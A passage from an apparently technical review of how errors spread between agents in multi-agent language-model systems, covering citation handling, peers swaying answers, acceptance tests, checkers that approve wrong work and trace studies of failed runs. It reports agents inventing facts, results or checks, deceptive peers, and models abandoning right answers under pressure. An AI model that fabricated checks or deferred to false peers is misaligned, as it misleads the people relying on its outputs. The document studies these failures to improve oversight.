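A designer can avoid most of this loss by having the harness store each source record and attach it to its claim by an identifier, so that the language model doesn't have to retype it. This is easy as long as claims stay separate, as they did in this experiment. When an agent merges four claims into one paragraph, the system still has to determine which record belongs to which sentence.

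### Fixed formats and shared objects

A schema check can reject a message with a missing field, a word where a number belongs, or a support status that isn't on the allowed list. In the *AppSci-Bench* case, a schema with a required field for the interface specification could have rejected the brief that left out the name file_data, but it could not have caught a brief with a wrong name.

The chain experiments don't settle whether a fixed format raises or lowers accuracy, because neither Cao and Dou nor Barrak isolated its effect. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between two ways of calling tools. With ordinary JSON calls, the model has to copy values from one result into the next call. In CaveAgent, the model instead writes Python code in a session that keeps its variables, so a table with thousands of rows can stay in memory and the code can refer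 to it by a short name.

CaveAgent outperformed the comparison methods in 11 of 12 settings on two tool-use benchmarks, and success on multi-turn retail tasks rose by up to 13.5%. It used 28.4% fewer total tokens. On one of the benchmarks, three open models scored between 94.0% and 94.7% with CaveAgent, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary JSON calls (94.4%). Ran and colleagues take this to suggest that the JSON protocol is a bottleneck alongside model size. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying less, because Python also lets a model use loops and conditions within a single step, which JSON calls don't allow.

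The same design could work for handoffs. An upstream agent could pass on the table itself instead of describing it, and the downstream agent could compute whatever it needs. In terms of the data-processing argument, the downstream agent would get the evidence as well as the message. But the table might not include why the upstream agent chose those rows.

Ran and colleagues show sharing between agents only in qualitative case studies and leave measuring it to future work. In one case study, several agents live in a simulated town and share one Python session. When a supervising agent changes the weather, all the residents see the change immediately, without being sent a message. An error in a shared object would reach them just as quickly, and Yu and colleagues' tests showed how much damage shared errors can do. The harness would need to log every change to a shared object, because no message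 would show which agent made it.

### Citing a source and being supported by it

A complete record can still name a source that doesn't support the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do and what evidence they use, distinguishes several relations that a single "source" field combines. The contract example shows how they differ if we suppose that the first agent's record names only the signature page.

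| Relation | In the contract example | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The record names the signature page as the source of 16 March | Yes |
| Relevance | The signature page belongs to this contract and carries a date | Yes |
| Support | The signature page establishes 16 March as the contract date | No |
| Contradiction | Another page gives a different date | Yes |
| Omission | The agent saw the cover page but left it out of the record | Yes |

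A program can check that the citation exists and that the page carries the date, and this record would pass. But a person or a model has to judge whether the page supports the claim, and extra logging can't replace that judgment. The survey therefore also classifies links by their origin. The harness can record that an agent opened a page, a judge can decide afterwards whether the page supports the claim, or the agent itself can declare a link, such as a citation it writes into its answer. Declared links are the weakest kind because the model may not have used the source.

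Wang, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish evidence from influence. A false memory entry can cause an action without being evidence for anything, so a log of what influenced a decision isn't a list of the evidence for it. They think anyone auditing an agent should spend money on ways to replay runs and on people who judge whether the evidence supports the decision, rather than on increasingly detailed logs. None of the benchmarks in their catalog evaluates the complete chain from source to outcome.

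### Right number, wrong account

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, measured how often a number comes from the cited source but means something else. They put 540 questions about US company filings to three agents, each using the same four-stage pipeline, in which the model writes search queries, extracts facts from the results, calculates, and writes a report with citations. The stages pass structured data to each other. The extraction format, for example, has fields for the entity, concept and period of each number. Within each agent, one model does all four stages, so the handoffs are between calls to the same model.

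NumTrace traces each number in the report to an exact place in a filing and then runs three checks. The value check tests whether the digits and the arithmetic match the source. The binding check tests whether the number refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope stated in the report. The support check tests whether the source is authoritative and current, and whether it backs both the number and its meaning.

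In one question, the agent had to find how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That figure does appear in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. The answer passes the value check and fails the other two. Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. If *V* and *B* are 1 when a number passes the value and binding checks and 0 when it fails, the error rate over *N* scored numbers is

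(1/*N*) × Σ *V*(1 − *B*).

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed the value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed the binding check | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Passed the binding check, questions on group holdings | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

The agents rarely miscopied numbers. Most of their errors were about what a number meant, especially when they had to add up a group's holdings, though the experiment covered only nine groups. These errors occurred even with fields for entity, concept and period, because an agent can fill in the fields wrongly. The experiment had no version without these fields, so we can't tell how many errors they prevented.

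A gate that only checks whether the number appears in the cited document would pass all the copied figures of this kind. Comparing the number with a known correct answer catches more of them, but 37 of the 374 such errors with a numeric reference answer matched it by luck. In one case, an agent answered a question about Apple's 2022 proxy statement with a 50% limit from the 2024 statement, and the limit happened to be the same in both.

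For each failure, NumTrace reports the first stage whose log differs from the reference answer. In the Point72 case this is extraction, where the model entered one firm's row as the group's holding. Zhu and colleagues warn that this label shows where an error first appears, not what caused it. The earlier search may have missed the other firms' filings. In a separate test with standard queries, the search found all the necessary passages for only 57% of questions.

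The audit itself makes errors. Fixing bugs in the scoring program raised Claude's pass rate for binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without changing Claude's answers. After the fixes, a financial analyst reviewed 360 of the scored numbers. When weighted to represent all the scored numbers, the analyst's verdicts imply that the program catches about 63% of binding errors and wrongly flags about 2% of correct numbers. That false-alarm rate is low for a gate, but the program, like Singh and Pawar's gates, had reference answers to compare with. NumTrace also audits only finished reports and doesn't test whether passing sources between agents improves those reports.

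### How models react to a citation

A poor citation matters more if it changes what the next agent believes. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Some claims had no citation, some had an invented one, and some cited a real publication. Citations gave only an author, a venue and a year, and the models had no source text to read. Many of the real publications came from a different field than the claim, including all those cited for general knowledge. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a citation's presence more than the effect of evidence.

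When the claims were false, the effect of invented citations depended on the model. They lowered the hallucination rate for Llama 3.1 8B (by 13.9 points), Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 6.5 points) and GPT 5.4 mini. They raised it by up to 4.6 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and hardly changed it for DeepSeek V3.2. When the claims were true, invented citations raised the rate for all seven models, by 3.2 to 22.3 points.

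Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations pressure models into denying correct facts. The numbers for Llama, Claude and GPT fit a simpler explanation, in which the models become more suspicious of any claim with a citation instead of deferring to authority, and so reject more false claims and also more true ones.

Part of the rise with true claims may come from replies that repeat a false citation rather than deny a fact. A small judge model, Qwen3-8B, labeled each reply as a hallucination or not, given both the truth of the claim and the details of the source. It might have counted a reply as a hallucination for repeating the invented source, even if the reply correctly accepted a true claim. The paper also overstates its main result when it calls true claims with invented citations the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 24% in that condition and 42% on false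 claims with no citation.

The venue's prestige made no consistent difference, so an invented paper in a minor journal had about the same effect as an invented one in *Nature*. The wording mattered more. Putting "According to" and the source's name before the claim was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the least risky for six. The designer of a handoff template could therefore change the results without changing the information.

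Earlier results for false claims were more uniform. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026), false citations raised the hallucination rates of all three models tested. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 24% without a citation to 64% with a random one and 61% with one that matched the subject. The newer experiment found a fall for GPT 5.4 mini, but the two experiments used different prompts and scoring as well as different models. Random citations also raised hallucination rates more than matching ones did for all three models. People seem to react differently. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but trusted those with random citations less than those with valid ones.

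### A record marked "unchecked"

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a reader uses a support status. Claude Opus 5 had to give the color code assigned to an item or abstain. The conversation contained a stored record, in the form of a tool result, that named a code. The code was wrong in 24 trials and right in 12, and nothing in the conversation showed whether it was right. In a second version, the record had ten more fields, including a support status of "unchecked" and a notice that retrieval is not verification.

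| How often the model followed the record | Plain record | Record marked "unchecked" |
|---|---|---|
| When the code was wrong | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| When the code was right | 11 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All trials | 25 of 36 | 18 of 36 |

The totals suggest that the warning made the model somewhat more cautious about every record, though with 36 trials in each condition, a difference of seven could be chance. The separate results for correct and wrong records are a worse comparison. With the warning, the model stopped using correct records and went on using wrong ones, but it had no way to tell them apart, so that contrast is presumably chance and not a sign that the warning did harm. The plain record also already had a field that gave its basis as "inferred", so the experiment compared a weak warning with a stronger one.

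The results also varied from day to day. When Bronder repeated the trials that had wrong codes and plain records four days later, the model followed 7 of 24 wrong codes, compared with 14 the first time.

Bronder's main question was whether the form of a message gives it authority, as the idea of confidence laundering implies. When a wrong code appeared in the model's own earlier message instead of in a tool result, the model never adopted it in 22 scorable trials, which suggests deference to the tool result. But a later test showed that the tool-result form was not necessary. The user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and the model followed the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. The user's instruction to consult a record may have mattered more than the record's form.

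In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that could look up the correct assignment. The model used it in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time. This doesn't show how often an agent would check a doubtful record when checking takes time or money, because the lookup was free and always right, and the instructions differed from those in the other tests.

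## Experiments on how the receiving agent treats what it is told

In most of Bronder's tests, the model had no answer of its own before it read the record. Other researchers let a model answer a question first, then show it other agents' answers and ask again. This measures how often the model gives up a right answer (the harm rate in the mathematical models) and how often it corrects a wrong one (the repair rate).

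### How often a right agent gives way

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, read one-line answers from six simulated peers, and then answered again. In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong one. In the split condition, three gave the right answer and the others each chose a different wrong one.

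| | Gave up a right answer: split peers | Gave up a right answer: all peers wrong | Corrected a wrong answer: split peers | Corrected a wrong answer: all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

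Compared with split peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the harm rate by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the repair rate by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. But the split condition already favors the right answer by three votes to one, so unanimous right peers only add to an existing majority, while unanimous wrong peers reverse it.

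Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of questions also differ in difficulty, since a model's wrong answers tend to come from harder questions. Their results on questions the model first got wrong allow a fairer comparison. On these questions, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer moved the model to that answer 56.8% of the time, and peers who unanimously gave the right answer corrected it 51.5% of the time. So these models seem to follow a unanimous group at similar rates whether or not it is right.

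Some of the changes had nothing to do with the peers' answers. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and Mistral and Llama changed 44%. Qu and colleagues had no condition without messages, so their results can't separate the effect of a message from the effect of revising. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) describes a protocol that separates them by keeping each agent's first answer fixed and comparing a revision after a message with a revision without one.

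They also report that giving a peer a job title such as "research director" makes models more likely to adopt that peer's answer, whether it is right or wrong. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the share of models' answers that switched to the titled peers' choice rose by about 30 points. But the peers without titles always backed the opposite answer, so each added title also moved a vote to the titled peers' side. Adding a single title without changing the votes had a smaller effect, raising the harm rate from 15.6% to 20.6% when peers were split.

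### Why a filter can't easily keep only the good changes

Ganguly and colleagues built IE-Prop to account for both correction and wrongful override, but it only estimates risk. A designer would rather block harmful changes of answer and keep the others, and *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) shows why this is difficult. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter can recognize harmful changes only as well as the available signals let it recognize right first answers.

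Hu measured how well a model's stated confidence, token probabilities and hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones. The best signal had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A filter that caught about 95% of harmful answer changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than chance.

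Prompts that ask for more thought have the same problem. When Qu and colleagues had the models reconsider after their second answer, the harm rate with unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and the repair rate with unanimous right peers fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both fell by a little over a third, so the models had become less likely to follow their peers but no better at telling good advice from bad. Step-by-step reasoning cut the same harm rate to 36.5% but also made models less likely to accept corrections.

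Hu's limit covers a narrow case, in which simulated peers sent only vote counts, sometimes with their confidence, and never an argument or a source. If a message names a page that the receiving agent can open, the agent has another way to judge the message. The formula also counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong, so some of the "beneficial" changes that a filter blocks may be worthless. Hu recommends adding information before the agent revises its answer. That information could be the sender's reasoning, its track record, its reply to a question, or the result of a test.

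### Asking the sender

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between two agents and can ask a question before the work continues. They first had annotators classify faults in 824 logs by what went wrong at the handoff.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Share in the logs | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong value or a broken structure passes as fact | 36.8% | 75.4% |
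| Data gap | A unit, condition or other detail is missing | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | Two agents use one name for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent without the skill for it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

The brief that left out file_data in *AppSci-Bench* would count as a data gap. The last column comes from later tests of AgentAsk. "Settled" means that AgentAsk asked nothing more at that handoff, not that anyone confirmed the reply was right. A handoff could therefore count as settled even if the upstream agent confidently repeated its mistake.

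AgentAsk decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. It was trained first to imitate a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. It is rewarded for a question if no further question is necessary and penalized if one is. It gets no reward or penalty for staying silent, so only a separate reward for the final result can reflect a fault it missed.

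Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the system. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, it rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

| Model asking the questions | Accuracy on school mathematics | Added latency | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.26% | – | – |
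| AgentAsk (4 billion parameters) | 94.86% | 8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.62% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.10% | 29% | 34% |

The abstract reports up to 4.69% more accuracy with less than 10% overhead, but these figures are for different systems, the accuracy gain for GPT-5 and the overhead for AgentAsk. The differences in the table are also small compared with the variation between runs, since AgentAsk's result has a standard deviation of 1.48 points.

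The gains across all five benchmarks are more convincing, but the senders' replies may not have caused them. A question such as "did you convert minutes to hours?" gives a hint, so the second model may be helping by solving part of the problem. A comparison in which that model comments on the message but gets no reply would separate the two effects.

### Reading the sender's reasoning

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two open models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, each answered 266 multiple-choice questions, then read the other's reasoning and answered again. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts.

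| | Phi-3: repaired | Phi-3: spoiled | Gemma-2: repaired | Gemma-2: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 20 of 23 | 1 of 35 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 51 |
| Machine learning | 6 of 6 | 2 of 104 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 105 |
| Networking | 11 of 16 | 3 of 82 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 89 |

Phi-3's accuracy rose from 83% to 95% after it read Gemma-2's reasoning, and Gemma-2's rose from 92% to 94%. Most of Phi-3's gain came from a better model's help. Gemma-2 alone got 245 questions right and Phi-3 got 252 with that help, so a designer could get most of the benefit by using Gemma-2 from the start. A third model, Llama 3.2, judged both revised answers and the original reasoning, and got 250 right.

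These harm rates are far lower than those of Qu and colleagues, but that doesn't mean written reasoning protects the receiving agent, because Phi-3 rarely saw a wrong argument. Gemma-2 was wrong on only 21 questions, yet Phi-3 still changed six right answers to wrong ones. If Gemma-2's mistakes caused all six, Phi-3 abandoned its answer in at least 29% of the cases where it was right and Gemma-2 was wrong.

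Sakib and Das define a distance between two agents' reasoning, one minus their similarity in meaning, which is supposed to flag unreliable exchanges before the final answer. Despite the paper's title, the experiment didn't test a monitor, and they don't report how well the distance flags unreliable exchanges or how much overhead it adds. Two agents that make the same mistake for the same reason would also have a distance near zero, so the measure would miss the error.

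### Learning whom to trust

A receiving agent that can't tell whether a message is correct may still be able to judge how reliable the sender has been. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past rounds of answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. After training, one model scored 86.5% on mathematics questions when it also saw the peers' current reasoning.

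The model had learned little about the peers, though. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles in the test, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one right, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The model evidently relied on the current messages, not the history. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. The agent first reads only the history and writes a profile of each peer, so a persuasive new answer can't influence the profiles. It then receives the profiles with the new question and the peers' new answers.

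The test used four peers. In the honest setting, the peers were four models of different strengths, all trying to answer correctly. In the adversarial setting, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible arguments for wrong answers. The gains that follow are averages for the six larger models, which had no special training, compared with reading the peers' answers and reasoning without any history.

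| Benchmark | Test questions | Honest peers | Adversarial peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90 | +1.5 points | +9.3 points |
| GPQA (science) | 40 | +0.4 points | +7.1 points |

So the method helps mainly against deliberate deception. With honest peers, the gain is between one and two questions out of 90 on MMLU-Pro and less than one out of 40 on GPQA. The method also requires a second model call and space for the history.

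Trust can also lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by over 40% when the historically reliable peer gave a wrong answer. Something similar could happen in practice when a good agent gets an unfamiliar kind of task or a developer replaces its model. Five rounds are also a short record, since an agent that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five in a row right. The history, as Zhou and colleagues define it, includes past questions and answers but doesn't mark which answers were right, so the receiving agent has to judge that too.

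### Giving each subtask its own test

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system that judges the result instead of the sender. A planning agent divides the job into subtasks and writes acceptance tests for each one. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are written instructions for a checking model. If a result fails any test, the agent sees why and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

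GPT-4.1 planned the work, and GPT-4o-mini carried out the subtasks and the checks. The researchers compared runs with the planner's tests, with a generic checker, and with no checks. The generic checker had tools but judged the work only against the subtask's instructions.

| Accuracy | No checks | Generic checker | Planner's tests | GPT-4.1 working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
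| Short programs | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Hard programming tasks | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

The planner's tests beat the generic checker on all five benchmarks. Part of that advantage may come from using GPT-4.1 to write the tests, since it is a stronger model than the generic checker. On olympiad problems, the gain over GPT-4.1 working alone was only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues put the added cost at around $0.001 per task.

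In one olympiad problem, the agents had to find a value of *x* that never solves (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever *a* is. One agent rearranged the equation into a fraction and concluded that 2 and −2 both qualify, because they make the denominator zero. But −2 also makes the numerator zero, so it solves the equation for every *a*. The generic checker received only the previous step and accepted both answers. The planner's test also received the original equation and rejected −2.

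Passing the tests says little about whether the final result is right. The published error rates for the hard programming tasks correspond to these counts:

| Final verdict | Right programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 14 | 17 |
| Failed a test | 16 | 27 |

Of the programs that passed the tests, 45% were right, compared with 37% of those that failed. The tests were still useful during the work, because a failure showed the agent what to fix. Programs that failed went back for another attempt, so the errors left at the end were mostly ones the tests couldn't detect. On school mathematics, every remaining wrong answer had passed. A downstream agent that sees such a result marked "verified" would have little reason to trust it more.

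The advantage also disappeared on the news questions with two other planners. With o3 as the planner, the generic checker scored 65.8% and the planner's tests 55.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4, the scores were 79.0% and 64.6%. For these questions, the tests in the main runs were mostly written instructions, about seven per job. Requiring a result to pass all of them rejects more good results. If each of seven independent tests wrongly fails 5% of good results, 30% of good results fail at least one.

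### When suspicion does more harm than good

Whether a more suspicious receiving agent does better depends on how often its sources are right. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on its own, and its peers always agree with each other. Qu and colleagues measured rates with and without a prompt to reconsider. Those rates give the following accuracy, assuming they hold for this mix of right and wrong answers and the peers' errors are independent of the agent's.

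| How often the peers are right | Accuracy without reconsidering | Accuracy with reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.8% | 76.1% |
| 50% | 55.5% | 60.6% |

The suspicious agent rejects too many corrections when its peers are good. Suspicion limits the damage when they are poor, but the agent would do better still by ignoring its peers and keeping its 70%.

Too many questions can also do harm. When Lin and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated questions from AgentAsk's training, accuracy on programming tasks fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, and the added latency rose from 3% to 18%.

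A designer can weigh these risks only if an experiment reports both kinds of mistake. Qu and colleagues, Hu, and Sakib and Das distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones, and Xu and colleagues report both wrong passes and wrong failures. Lin and colleagues don't report how often a question made a good handoff worse. Zhou and colleagues test misplaced trust directly, but otherwise report accuracy, which doesn't separate repairs from harm.

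### Checkers that share the author's mistakes

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the author will approve them. The generic checker in the VERIMAP experiment looks like an example. On the hard programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked the programs, and it passed all 53 wrong ones even though it could run code. But Xu and colleagues didn't have a different model of similar strength check the programs, so the cause could also be that GPT-4o-mini is bad at checking programs, whoever wrote them.

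In Hu's group experiments, shared mistakes often persisted after agents read each other's answers and revised their own. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference, and a correct minority usually lost the vote. Groups locked in on a wrong answer for 5% to 18% of the hard items in ARC, a set of science questions, compared with 25% to 55% on TruthfulQA.

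Using different models isn't enough to fix the problem. Groups of mixed models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71% to 77% of their best member. Disagreement among the peers did help, since a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as one whose members disagreed. Showing a reviewer five similar answers may therefore put more pressure on it without giving it more evidence.

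Two other results are consistent with shared blind spots but don't prove them. In Zhou and colleagues' honest setting, Gemini 3 Flash was also the strong peer, and the two Gemini models gained little from reading its answers. The researchers suspect that the answers contained no information those models lacked, but the models also had less room to improve. Gemini was also poor at correcting errors in Barrak's pipelines, where it mostly reviewed answers from the same model.

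None of these studies isolates the effect of using the same model to produce and check the work. A cleaner experiment would have several models check the same set of outputs, including some from each model. Researchers could then see whether each model misses more errors in its own work than equally capable checkers do.

For many handoffs, what the checker can see probably matters more than which model it runs on. Hu recommends a verifier with independent access to the answer, although the group experiments didn't include one. In the contract example, even a second copy of the first agent could be a useful checker if it had the scan and instructions to list every date.

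## What logged failures of multi-agent systems show

Most of the experiments so far controlled what one agent told the next. Trace studies instead examine failures that researchers didn't cause. A trace is the full log of a run, including every message, tool call and result. Researchers read traces, usually of failed runs, and label what went wrong and where. Several people label some of the same traces independently to check whether they apply the labels the same way.

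*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that failed runs often finish without any hard error signal, so somebody has to read the traces to find them. A trace of the contract example would show three agents that each finished their job normally.

### Fourteen failure modes

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy that several later studies use. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. They applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, which simulates a software company.

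Human experts who labelled the same traces reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction for chance matters because most modes are absent from most traces, so even careless labellers would often agree. If chance alone produced 80% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that the experts agreed on 97.6% of labels. But they compared their labels on only a few traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the collection, and its kappa against human labels was 0.77. *MAESTRO* found that model judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

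These are the modes in the two groups that concern handoffs and verification.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.3%** |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what its reasoning calls for | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds although something is unclear | 6.8% |
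| Conversation reset | An agent restarts the conversation for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that others need | 0.85% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Incorrect verification | A check approves wrong work | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks, or the check leaves something out | 8.2% |
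| Premature termination | The run stops before the work is complete | 6.2% |

One run can have several labels, and the shares of all 14 modes add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels, not of runs. Wang and colleagues applied the same modes to 95 failed runs and found an average of 2.9 per run. They found incorrect verification in 44 runs, which is 46% of the runs but about 16% of the labels.

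In three of the modes, information fails to get from one agent to another: failure to ask, ignored input and withholding. Together they account for less than 10% of the labels, while missing, incomplete and incorrect checks account for 17.3%. Withheld information may be undercounted, because someone reading the log has to notice that it is missing.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case of inadequate checking that resembles confidence laundering. The later stages of a sequential pipeline committed to a confident probability without verifying that the upstream evidence had any substance.

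MAST's failure percentages may not apply to agents that work separately. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each MAST system share an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three modes make up about a fifth of MAST's failure labels, and step repetition, at 15.7%, is the most common of all 14 modes.

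### Mismatched formats

None of MAST's 14 failure modes is a mismatched message format, so MAST gives no basis for the claim that format mismatches are the largest category of failure. Popular accounts of MAST sometimes blame them anyway. *why do multi agent llm systems fail*, a blog post by the vendor futureagi, puts them in the group of misalignment between agents. That group is smaller than system design, which accounts for 44.2% of labels.

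The closest evidence for the claim comes from *MASLab* (2025), which presents a common code base for multi-agent methods. *MASLab* analyzed AgentVerse, a system in which a model must first name a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 53% of the wrong outputs on general-knowledge questions and 57% on mathematics. The figure was 22% on science questions, though the published shares for that test add up to 102%. *MASLab* chose AgentVerse because its results were an outlier, so these shares aren't typical. Format errors are also easier to notice than most, because the system gave no final answer in these cases.

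### Finding the responsible agent and step

MAST labels the kind of failure, but a developer also needs to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Who&When, a corpus of 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and similar work. Of these runs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team for each question.

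Each run has one label for the responsible agent and one for the decisive step. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If *τ* is the run as it happened and *τ*′ is the run with one mistake corrected, the mistake is decisive when

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the label goes to the earliest.

Under this definition, correcting a mistake also makes all later steps right, so fixing the first mistake would always save the run, even if the agents had repaired it themselves and failed for another reason. In practice, the annotators looked for the most severe mistakes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses the corpus as a test, instead describes the decisive step as the one at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. In the contract example, the mistake to correct is the choice of 16 March, but the failure becomes unrecoverable only when the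 letter goes out.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed. They worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems with the mistake corrected.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could find the agent and step responsible for a failure. They tried three methods. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages their results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question.

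| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that "the best method" identifies the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time, but the two figures come from different methods. The best result for the step is less than three percentage points above guessing. On CaptainAgent runs, when the methods weren't given the task's correct answer, all three were worse than guessing at finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, they almost never found the right step.

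Later results are better but still modest. *DeFA* (2026) retested the step-by-step method, which found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. The 60% figure is less impressive because two thirds of the corpus are CaptainAgent runs, which have at most ten steps, so a margin of three either way can cover most of a run. Zhang and colleagues excluded these runs for that reason when they tested with a margin. On the longer Magentic-One runs, their step-by-step method came within three steps in only 18% of cases.

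*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues that a method can score well by learning where in a run the labels tend to fall, so it should get credit only for how much it improves on a guess based on position. The paper also cites studies arguing that labelling a single step often makes no sense, because a run can fail for several reasons.

According to *ReCast* (2026), the builders of a newer corpus, Who&When Pro, injected an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure. *CoEvo-RSI* tests only the corpus's multi-agent runs because, it reports, methods already find the cause almost every time in the single-agent runs.

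### Where errors start and how they travel

Wang and colleagues re-examined many of the original Who&When runs to find where each error entered, what carried it onward, and whether anything in the run contradicted it. They studied 95 failed runs: 29 from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent and 7 from the MAST collection. A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each trace in full and completed a 38-field record, citing a specific step or line for every event. It recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

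| How the error began | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| An invented fact, result or check | 25 |
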